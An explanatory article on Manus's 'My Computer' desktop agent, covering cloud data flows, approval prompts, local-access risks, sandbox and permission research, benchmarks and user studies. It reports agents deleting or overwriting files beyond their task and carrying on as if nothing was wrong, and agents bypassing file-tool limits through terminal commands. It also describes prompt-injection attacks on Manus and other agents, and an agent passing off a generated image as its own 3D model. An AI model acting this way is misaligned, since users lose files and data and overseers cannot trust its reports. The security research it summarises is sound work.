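The remaining example best shows how the parts work together. Someone is out without a laptop and urgently needs to send a client a contract stored on their home computer. Manus described the task in a few sentences, and the version below fills in the steps and uses an invented client called Harlow.

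Before leaving, the user authorises the folder of contracts, links Gmail to Manus through a connector and leaves the computer on with Manus Desktop running.

1. **The phone** sends the request to Manus' cloud: find the final Harlow contract and email it to the client. Nothing has left the house.
2. **Manus' cloud** plans the task. The model writes a command that searches the folder for file names containing "Harlow", and the cloud sends it to the home computer. Still nothing has left the house.
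3. **The home computer** runs the search, after any approval that the app requires, and finds two versions of the contract. The app returns the results, so the names and locations of both files leave the house.
4. **The home computer** extracts the text of both versions, because the model could not tell from the names which one was final. All of that text leaves the house, including the draft that the client was never meant to see.
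5. **The home computer** uploads the version that the model has chosen. A complete copy of the contract leaves the house.
6. **Manus' cloud** hands the copy to Gmail through the connector, and Google's servers send the email. The home computer has no part in this.
7. **Manus' cloud** sends a confirmation to the phone. The original file is still on the home computer.

According to Manus's documentation, the planning takes place in the cloud, the agent finds the file on the home computer, any content it reads becomes part of the task, and the email goes out through the cloud. The other details are inferred. The model almost certainly receives the file names, since it has to choose between them, but it would not need to read the contracts if one had an obvious name.

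The attachment most likely passes through Manus' servers on its way to Google, because a connector links Gmail to Manus' service. If the file goes into a cloud sandbox, a copy could remain there after the email is sent, because a sleeping sandbox keeps its files. With OpenClaw, the home computer can send an attachment straight to the email service, and the model's provider receives only what the agent reads.

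### Files and uploads

The agent sends material to the cloud as it works, so users cannot assume that their files stay on the computer. Some launch coverage gave a different impression, such as The Next Web's report that My Computer could work on files and applications "without the user having to upload anything to a server". The report is right that users no longer have to upload files by hand, and Manus confirms that choosing a folder does not upload it.

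Manus addressed this most clearly in its November 2026 documentation, eight months after the launch. But it had already written in its spring help page that planning happens in the cloud, and a model there could not have used a file's contents without receiving them.

How much data leaves the computer depends on the task and on how the agent does it. To sort a Downloads folder by file type, the agent needs only the file names. To add up a column in a spreadsheet, it can write a script that runs locally and returns one number, or it can read the whole sheet and send every row to the cloud. People with sensitive data can ask for the local script, although the agent may still open a file or two to see how the data is arranged. Manus advises against using a folder that contains passwords, keys or personal data that the task does not need.

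### The models behind the agent

The Next Web also reported that Manus ran on "Meta's own proprietary model stack", which is very probably wrong. In December 2025, when Meta agreed to buy the company, The Decoder's *Meta pays 3 billion for Manus AI* described Manus as a product built on competitors' models. 吕 (2026) later wrote in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争*) that Manus had no foundation model of its own that December and used models from Anthropic and other companies.

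In the December announcement, AWS said that Manus used Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies, to pick the most suitable model for each kind of work. AWS did not name the models. Meta was still developing its next model family, Avocado, which The Decoder expected in the first half of 2026. The Next Web itself reported in March that Meta was still preparing to combine Avocado with Manus' agent.

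No available source names the model that ran My Computer in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude is the most likely candidate, since Manus had relied on it from the beginning, but Meta could have changed suppliers after buying Manus without announcing it. Manus' *AI capabilities*, from mid-2026, lists ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that power features in the apps customers build with Manus, but it does not identify the model that runs the agent.

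This matters to anyone who gives the agent private files. The text of the Harlow contract would go to Manus and probably to whichever company supplied the model. OpenClaw users choose that company, while Manus users choose between variants such as 1.6 Lite and 1.6 Max, whose names do not identify the supplier.

### A computer that has to stay on

Manus cannot reach a computer that is off or asleep. At launch, the company said users could assign tasks from anywhere as long as the computer was on and Manus Desktop was running. The computer also needs an internet connection, because the agent makes every decision in the cloud. If the connection fails during a task, the agent cannot plan the next step, even if all the files are on the local disk.

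A Mac mini on a shelf meets these conditions easily. A laptop often does not, because it goes to sleep when its owner closes the lid, as many people do before going out without it. This also affects scheduled work. My Computer cannot tidy the Downloads folder at seven in the morning if the laptop is asleep. Manus' later app has a setting that keeps the computer awake, but only while it is plugged in. For bots and servers that must never stop, the company now recommends renting one of its cloud machines.

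## Approval prompts and the risks of local access

My Computer runs commands in the user's terminal, so a bad command can damage the user's files. The main safeguard at launch was a prompt that let the user approve or refuse a command before it ran. Manus published two different accounts of when that prompt would appear.

In its launch post of 16 March 2026, Manus promised that "every terminal command requires your explicit approval before execution". Users could click "Allow Once" for a single command or "Always Allow" for tasks they trusted. Manus later wrote on a help page that commands run automatically once the user has authorised a folder, and that the agent "only asks for confirmation on sensitive commands". The help page has no exact date, but a copy stored on 1 May is marked "Updated over a month ago", so the text probably dates from the second half of March.

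Under the first rule, a user who asks the agent to tidy a folder gets a prompt even for a harmless command, such as listing the files. Under the second, the agent lists, renames and moves files without asking, and the user may see only the result. Manus did not define "sensitive" on the help page, so users could not know in advance whether overwriting a file would trigger a prompt. When they approved a risky operation, they could limit the permission to the current task or path.

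Manus may have relaxed the rule soon after the launch, or the launch post may have simplified it. The help page is later and more specific, so it is probably the better guide to how the app worked by April. The launch post called the user the commander and the agent the executor, and added that "That relationship will never change." In September, Manus Studio introduced three permission modes.

The stricter rule would also have been awkward for scheduled tasks, because a prompt would delay the morning cleanup of the Downloads folder until somebody responded. To avoid this, the user would presumably have to choose "Always Allow" beforehand.

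### What a user can check when renaming 300 invoices

If an accountant asks the agent to rename 300 invoices by date and supplier, the number of approval prompts under the launch rule depends on how the agent writes the commands.

If it sends a separate command for each file, the accountant gets 300 prompts like this one:

`mv scan_0212.pdf 2026-03-02_Norfield.pdf`

The accountant can see which file will change and its new name, but has to open the invoice to check the date and supplier. At five seconds a prompt, the clicking alone takes 25 minutes.

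If the agent writes a script, the accountant gets one prompt. It might show the whole script or only a line such as `python3 rename_invoices.py`, which shows almost nothing about what the script does. A programmer could read the full script to check which folder it works on and whether it deletes anything, but most accountants could not.

Both methods can hide the same mistake. If Norfield sent two invoices on 2 March, both get the same new name. On a Mac, `mv` normally overwrites an existing file without warning, so one invoice is lost. To catch this with separate commands, the accountant would have to remember at prompt 212 a name they approved at prompt 41. With a script, they would have to notice that it never checks for duplicates. Under the help page's rule, there might be no prompt at all, because the accountant has already authorised the folder and Manus may not treat renaming as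 sensitive.

A better check is to ask the agent for a sorted list of old and new names before it changes anything, so that duplicates are easy to spot, and then have it work on a copy of the folder.

Manus did not explain in the launch post how much "Always Allow" covers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of choosing how much a permission should cover in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. To replace one word in a file, Codex wrapped the edit in a long command with extra checks. Its "don't ask again" option would then have allowed any later edit made with the same tool. A permission for that exact command would have been useless, since the same command would never come up again. If "Always Allow" covered every command that starts with `python3`, the accountant's approval of one renaming script would extend to any Python script.

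### Mistaken commands

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing local files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most involve coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which run commands on the user's computer as My Computer does. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

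Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the reports gave the outcome, 40% of the damage was permanent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's response is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Some of the mistakes were simple, such as deleting files that users had asked the agents to rename or archive. One agent tried to delete a file called "~", which the terminal treats as shorthand for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. In another case, a user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

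The model chose a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports and followed planted instructions in 21. Ordinary mistakes therefore seem more common, although attacks may be undercounted because people notice a missing folder more readily than a stolen password. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often a typical task goes wrong, because people rarely post about tasks that went well.

Limiting the agent to one folder would prevent some of this damage, if the app enforces the limit. Manus did not explain in its launch post or spring help page whether anything stops a command from acting outside the authorised folder. A program started from an ordinary terminal can open most files that the user can open. In 77 of the reports, agents could use terminal commands to get around restrictions on their other file tools. Manus may have guarded against this, but users could not tell from its published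 rules.

### Instructions planted in files and pages

Any invoice the agent reads could contain a prompt injection. An accountant can't avoid this risk by refusing outside documents, because the job requires reading them.

Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed in 2025 that a document could make the cloud version of Manus give an outsider control of its virtual machine. The researcher, who had informed the company on 1 June 2025, described its commitment to specific fixes as unclear. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, cites a second demonstration called SilentBridge and gives Manus 2 out of 15 for its default defences. Adversa based that score on public research and company documents about the cloud agent.

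Neither covers My Computer. There seems to be no published security test of the desktop feature, though a small or recent one may exist. Nobody outside the company has shown how My Computer responds to planted text in a local file, or whether an approval prompt would appear in time. The cloud findings still matter because both versions use the same kind of agent loop, and on a home computer a hijacked agent can also reach the user's own files.

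The risk of prompt injection depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automatic checker reviewed their actions. Without the checker, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

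Anthropic commissioned the test, and an attacker who adapts to a particular product may succeed more often than a fixed set of scenarios. Even so, the gap between 0.09% and 19.03% is too large to ignore. Manus does not tell users which model runs My Computer, so they can't know which result is closer to their situation.

### The access an agent inherits

A program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it. On a personal computer, those rights cover private documents, the browser cookies that keep the user signed in to websites, and any keys for remote servers. An agent needs none of these to rename invoices, but a command it runs may be able to read them all.

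Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) call this "ambient authority" in *TClone*. They measured how much of it goes unused in tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work in browsers, office programs and other applications. An ordinary system exposed more than 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. An agent doing the tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. A person doing the same tasks also needed only a small part of this access.

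The measurements come from Linux and a research agent, so the exact proportions may not apply to My Computer. They also don't show how to remove the excess, because the files a task needs are much easier to list after it finishes than before it starts.

Huang and colleagues propose recording which resources each application uses while a person operates it, then restricting the agent to those resources. They found that this protects sensitive data in many application tasks, but agents also run scripts and automation tools that people rarely use. My Computer relies heavily on scripts, so restricting it to what people normally use would probably block much of its work.

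TClone gives the agent a copy of the whole workspace, including open programs, and the user can keep or discard the agent's changes. Making the copy took as little as about a fifth of the time needed to clone a conventional virtual machine. TClone cannot undo an email or a payment once it has been sent, so it can require approval before either leaves the copy.

Manus relies on the command line, which affects this risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a terminal command is often easier to audit than a series of clicks but usually carries more authority, so each mistake can do more damage. A faulty line in a script can rename all 300 invoices, whereas a misplaced click might open the wrong one.

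### Sandboxes and permissions

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They want the surrounding software to treat the model as an operating system treats an untrustworthy user. To see how far current products are from this, they ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three similar agents, mostly with the recommended default settings.

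| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded, out of 16 | Attacks that did not apply | Successes among the 5 sandbox tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite that runs many tools in small sandboxes | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Nanobot | Very small core program, with its Linux sandbox switched on | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 0 | 1 |

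The sandbox tests checked whether an attacker could, for example, change the agent's own program or collect passwords from the host computer. All five attacks worked on OpenClaw, while only two succeeded across the other three agents combined. NemoClaw still failed 11 tests overall because its container protects the computer from the agent but does little to separate users and skills inside the container. Some of those failures would hardly matter to someone who is the only user of My Computer.

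Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in up to three attempts. The table therefore shows what an attacker can achieve, not how often users are attacked. The sandbox column is the most relevant to My Computer, which runs without a virtual machine and is therefore closer to OpenClaw's default than to the other three designs.

A sandbox would also take away some of what Manus advertised. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox did not suit the work. For example, it blocked software builds or access to the graphics processor, and repeated requests to run commands outside it led users to switch it off. Manus promoted My Computer for building Mac apps and using idle graphics processors, so its users would have the same complaints about a sandbox.

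Permissions for individual tools are a lighter restriction. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system, in which an app must declare that it needs the camera or the user's location. It applies this system to MCP servers, programs that supply agents with tools through a common standard. The researchers collected the 296 most popular servers, generated permission lists automatically, and sent 96 of the lists to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. Enforcing the permissions added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

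With such a system, a tool for renaming invoices could have access to one folder and none to the internet. It could still give every invoice the wrong name, because access control cannot prevent misuse of a permission the tool needs.

### Reviewing changes after the work

For mistakes like the lost Norfield invoice, postponing the user's decision may be the most useful design. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can undo the command. At the end, the user reviews the combined result. Because reading a secret can't be undone, YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive locations.

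In the invoice example, the accountant would see the proposed new names and the overwritten file while the originals were still intact. Deciding whether to accept those changes would be much easier than deciding whether to approve a script in advance.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command also damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage in the other three, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, and the success rate stayed about the same, at 99% against 98%.

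The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. In a folder with thousands of files, a tired user might accept a long list of changes as quickly as they would approve a prompt. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, which My Computer does not support.

### A plan that planted text cannot change

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) attacked prompt injection more directly by adapting CaMeL, a 2025 security design for agents that use text-based tools, to agents that operate a computer through the screen. The design separates planning from reading:

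1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before anyone shows it the screen. The plan includes alternatives for situations the model expects, such as a cookie banner covering the page.
2. A second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions from the plan, such as where a button is.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and uses the answers to choose among the alternatives.

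If an agent's planner never reads the text on the screen, that text cannot add a new action to the plan. Most agents, including Manus, do not separate planning from screen text in this way.

This protection prevents the agent from completing many tasks. Of 109 OSWorld tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected agent completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when given five attempts. The paper highlights the higher figure, but achieving that rate in practice would require someone to tell which of the five attempts succeeded. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

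Newer models would probably complete more tasks, because success depended mainly on the planner and Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. The drawbacks may also be smaller for an agent that works mostly through commands, because plans for screen-based tasks needed an average of 41 tool calls and about 40 branches, while the original text-based version of CaMeL needed about five calls and four branches.

A fixed plan would suit the invoice job well. The planner could write "read the date and supplier, then rename the file" without seeing any invoice. An instruction hidden in an invoice could not make the agent send an email, because the plan has no step for that, but it could still make the second model return a false supplier name. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, in which misleading on-screen content can push the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan. They tried two additional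 checks, and neither stopped this reliably.

Training the model to recognise danger is easier to add to an existing product but gives weaker protection. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ordinary computer tasks, examples of avoiding hazards and examples of refusing harmful requests. The model completed 54.17% of OSWorld tasks but avoided harm in only 64.30% of cases in a separate safety test, so an agent with this training would still need other protection.

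### How often people read what they approve

Approval prompts work only if someone reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a more revealing experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one normal prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

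Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own checker. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Neither point easily explains the drop during a session, which fatigue would produce. An average Manus task involved about 50 tool calls. Not all of them would have been terminal commands, but under the launch rule a long local task could bring a user to the same stage in one sitting.

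People without a software background did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these overreaching actions.

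That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many probably considered helpful. Without the call, the share falls to 32%. These participants were much more alert than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 prompts and each one described the action in everyday language. Users have to work out what a terminal command does before they can decide whether to approve it.

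Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, an automatic reviewer let routine actions through and flagged all seven unrequested ones, but participants still approved 46% of those. People in another group set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this last group separately, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one. It still suggests that people like to be asked about an action even when they won't examine it closely.

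According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Fifty approvals may therefore not show that a user trusts the agent, and it could be a mistake for an app to stop asking because of them.

### Whether the prompts are worth having

The argument for approval prompts is that they let users stop an action before it does damage, some of which can't be undone, such as sending an email or revealing a password to an outsider. In Yan's simulation, all seven unrequested actions would have gone ahead with an agent that never asked for approval, but people who saw a prompt for every action stopped most of them.

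That result may make My Computer look better than it is, though. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of actions like buying travel insurance, while Manus asked users to judge terminal commands. Even an attentive accountant may not be able to tell whether a script will overwrite an invoice. In 31 of the cases Zhong and colleagues examined, prompts did not give the user enough information to judge the command's effect.

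Critics can go further and argue that prompts mostly shift blame to the user. People approve nearly everything, miss most dangerous commands and get worse as the session goes on. They may also feel safer than they are. Yan's participants reported feeling a high degree of control under all three systems, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through.

This is a good argument against asking about every command, but a weaker one against asking at all. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but people evidently read a prompt when it explains what the agent intends to do. Consistent with this, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents' approval systems and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions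 that matter. The simulation had to assume how quickly people tire of prompts, so its exact rates are uncertain.

The help page's rule could therefore be safer in practice than the stricter promise in the launch post. That depends on which commands Manus treats as sensitive and how clearly the app explains them, and Manus published neither a list nor test results with the rule. The accountant would benefit more from one prompt showing that 300 files will get new names, that two of those names are identical and that nothing will leave the folder than from 300 prompts showing `mv`.

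## How well Manus does its tasks

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how well My Computer works. The closest is AI Tool Briefing's *Manus My Computer vs OpenClaw vs Claude Computer Use (2026)*, an anonymous comparison that calls My Computer "the most polished experience right now". Its verdict consists of ratings such as "Fast" and "Easy", which readers cannot check. It also lists "cloud-processed screenshots" under privacy, although My Computer worked mainly through typed commands at launch, so the comparison may not be based on a close examination of the product.

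Researchers have tested the cloud agent several times, and some of their findings probably apply to My Computer, which uses the same planning loop. An agent that misreads a request or stops halfway in the cloud is likely to do so on a Mac too. But a cloud task normally starts on a clean Linux machine, while a home computer may hold years of duplicate files and outdated software. Even `sed -i`, a common command for editing text in a file, needs different options on Linux and on a Mac. Cloud tests also cannot measure how often a home computer drops its connection, or how often the agent damages a personal file unrelated to the task.

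### GAIA

At its launch in March 2025, Manus supported its claims with results from GAIA, a set of 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, sorted the questions into three levels:

- **Level 1** takes at most about five steps and one tool. One question is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to a US government website.
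- **Level 2** takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools. The agent might have to read the label on a photographed pint of ice cream and compare its butterfat with the federal standard.
- **Level 3** can take any number of steps. One question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and ends with the minutes that a colleague of one of them spent in space.

Each question has one short correct answer, which a program checks automatically. People answered 92% correctly in 2023, while GPT-4 with plugins managed 15%.

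The table compares the scores that Manus published in March 2025 with the best result on the official *GAIA Leaderboard* in June 2026.

| | Manus, March 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research, early 2025 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 97.85% |
| Level 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 91.82% |
| Level 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 87.76% |

Manus ran the test itself, with the same settings as its public product, and took OpenAI's scores from OpenAI's announcement. Its lead was large on Levels 1 and 3 but only one percentage point on Level 2. Manus did not specify in its notes on the chart whether it used the 166 questions with published answers or the 300 whose answers Mialon and colleagues withheld. Published answers can end up in a model's training data, and the leaderboard has since stopped accepting results on the public questions because they were no longer informative.

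Some rankings still overstate the old result. Steel, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists Manus's Level 1 score of 86.5% in a ranking based on average scores across all three levels. The unweighted average of Manus's three scores is 71.4%.

The system ranked first in June 2026 scored 93.36% overall, slightly above the human result from 2023, and did better on the hardest questions than Manus did on the easiest. It combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two other models. Most of the other leading systems also combine models from several companies, so Manus's approach of building on other companies' models is now common among them.

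An agent that is accurate on average can still be inconsistent. Princeton University's *Benchmark* rates 15 agents on GAIA for both accuracy and consistency across repeated runs. The most accurate agent answered 79.2% correctly and scored 0.75 out of 1 for consistency, while an agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.81. The more consistent agent might be the better choice for a job that runs every morning, such as tidying the Downloads folder.

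GAIA barely tests whether an agent can change files. Its questions may include a spreadsheet or an image, but on websites the agent never has to do more than click, and only the final answer is scored. An agent could get full marks without moving or renaming a file.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whole jobs. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, floor plans, animated videos and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

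Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

In October 2025 Manus ranked first of six agents, completing six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. The evaluators also compared pairs of agents directly, which gives a fuller picture because unfinished work counts too. On that scale, which works like chess ratings, Manus scored 509 and Grok 4 scored 468, meaning evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Grok 4's about 56% of the time. The human professionals' score was 1,000.

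Across all agents, 45.6% of submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents often failed because they could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building design or playing a game.

In 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through the command line and two when it used a screen and mouse. These numbers are very small, but they give some support to Manus's decision to launch My Computer with command-line control.

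Later versions of Manus hardly improved on this test. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public ranking, had these results in July 2026:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.17% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% |
| Manus 1.5 | 2.50% |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.50% |

Manus had reported a 15% gain in quality for version 1.5 on its own tests, but that version completed no more of the index's projects than version 1.0. The index records so few successes that it can fail to show a modest improvement. Version 1.6 Max, the strongest variant available when My Computer launched, completed one more project, for a total of seven. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork, a direct competitor of My Computer, completed ten.

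The figure for Fable 5 is slightly uncertain. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported an earlier score of 16.1%, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

### Agents on a full desktop in 2026

The newest results also give an idea of what agents can do with an ordinary computer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three top-ranked models used a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and LibreOffice for documents. The agents could type commands, take screenshots and use the mouse. They had up to 24 hours for each project and a powerful graphics processor if they needed one.

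A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. The researchers added this step because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Each project had a budget of up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and Manus therefore comes from the larger budget and better surrounding software. Manus might have scored higher under the same conditions, though probably not five times higher.

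Even the best agent's work often had obvious faults. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models did, but the ring's rounded prongs looked unprofessional on closer inspection. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was supposed to show it. A client would have noticed the mismatch only by opening the 3D file.

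An automatic judge did not reliably catch such problems. The researchers adjusted it until it matched human ratings of older agents, including Manus 1.6 Max, then used it on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. This is a reason to be cautious about any company's tests of its own agent unless people checked the results.

Agents do better on browser tasks. As of July 2026, the best results Steel listed were 98.5% on WebVoyager and 74.3% on WebArena, two tests of tasks on websites. These scores came from systems other than Manus, but they suggest that browser tasks are safer to delegate than design projects.

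The freelance projects are far harder than the work most My Computer users have in mind. Renaming invoices does not require professional taste, so a 2.92% success rate on design, video and other commissioned work does not imply a 97% failure rate on such chores. The time a job takes a person is also a poor guide to its difficulty for an agent. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents finished some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

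High scores on the index would also be limited evidence of how well an agent does tasks at home. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Home users often work out what the task really is only when they are halfway through it.

### What happened when beginners used Manus

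In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people work with the cloud version of Manus and with Operator, an OpenAI agent that has since become part of ChatGPT agent. The participants wrote their own requests, whereas benchmarks give an agent carefully written ones. Most of them used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

The researchers first examined the marketing of 102 products to see what companies said agents were for, then chose three matching tasks:

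- plan a three-day holiday, including flights and accommodation
- make slides for a ten-minute talk
- decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development

Each person did two of the tasks over Zoom, with 20 minutes per task, and described their thoughts while working. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and answered interview questions.

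| Task | Manus | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| Spending $2,000 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| Slides | 90.6 | 69.8 |

Manus's advantage on slides is the most reliable of these differences. The others could easily be due to chance, because only 9 to 13 people did each task with each agent and the researchers didn't correct for making three comparisons. The scores also measure how usable people found the agents, not the quality of results such as the holiday plan.

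Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had kept simple, and many were impressed. One said Manus or Operator had done research and slides that "would've taken me weeks to put together". But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one technical error, and the interviews revealed problems that would matter more in longer or riskier work.

People did not know how much to put in the first message. Some entered only the first step, expecting to continue from there, but the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote very long instructions because they feared the agent would do a lot of unwanted work. When Operator asked one participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was asking them to make the slides: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".

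Several people did not want to hand over passwords or let an agent book a trip they had not checked. They had some reason to be careful, since Manus recommended nonexistent courses to one participant. Another participant lost confidence in the agent because it never asked what kind of hotel room they wanted.

Participants asked for a pause button and for ways to change a small part of the result. To one participant, removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed themselves or their own computers. Manus, by contrast, gave so much detail about its progress that people missed the important parts.

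My Computer could make some of these difficulties worse. One participant was surprised that Manus built slides in HTML, the code used for web pages, and would probably find a terminal script even harder to follow. A vague first message is also riskier when the agent starts by moving the user's only copies of their files. The study had no comparison group without an agent, so it cannot show whether Manus saved anyone time.

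### Reports from users

MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus* reports crashes like those other early users met in March 2025, but still describes the agent as intuitive and promising. The magazine first asked Manus to list journalists who cover Chinese technology. Manus initially named only five, then expanded the list to 30 when the tester pressed it, according to Fast Feed's summary of the article.

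Later reports are more favourable, but they are less independent or less rigorous. Manus published a customer story about Ascendea, a company that used the agent to write 303 standard operating procedures in one day. Ascendea's representative, Rob, estimated that two people would have needed about 14 weeks. Sales staff hired in April 2026 used the documents and began client work within days. Manus chose this customer for its publicity, and the number of documents does not show how many needed corrections.

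Silva's *Manus AI vs ChatGPT vs Claude* compared the three services on 100 tasks each in 2026. Manus succeeded in 94% of them, Claude in 89% and ChatGPT in 87%. The average Manus task took 3.2 minutes and cost $0.42. These are one user's results, and only the Manus setup is labeled "optimized". The five-point gap between Manus and Claude could also be due to chance.

### What a local task costs

There is no published average cost per task for My Computer, but it can be roughly estimated from cloud tasks, which use credits at the same rate. Sacra's 2025 analysis, *Manus at $90M/year*, put the usual range at 200 to 900 credits a task. A credit then cost one cent, so a task cost $2 to $9. At the March 2026 price of half a cent, the same task would cost $1 to $4.50 if Manus still charged the same number of credits.

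A $20 subscription with 4,000 credits would then cover 4 to 20 tasks a month. The free allowance of 300 credits a day would be enough for one light task. Silva's average of $0.42 equals 84 credits at that price, so many of those tasks were probably smaller than the ones Sacra had in mind or used a cheaper variant.

Renaming 300 invoices with one script would probably cost near the bottom of the range, but a job in which the agent reads every invoice could easily cost more than the top. A user can estimate the cost by trying ten invoices first.

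Costs may have fallen since Manus released version 2.0 in September 2026, which introduced Cascade, a new version of the software around the model that runs the agent. The company reported that Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less. These figures come from one tested configuration, so results may differ for other tasks and models. Future AGI notes the same limit for the token saving.

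Cost fell by more than token use, so the average token became about 11% cheaper. More caching or sending some of the work to a cheaper model could explain this. If Manus passed the full 32% saving on to customers, the estimate for a typical task would drop to between $0.68 and $3.06. The company's figures do not show whether it did, or whether Cascade completes more tasks successfully.

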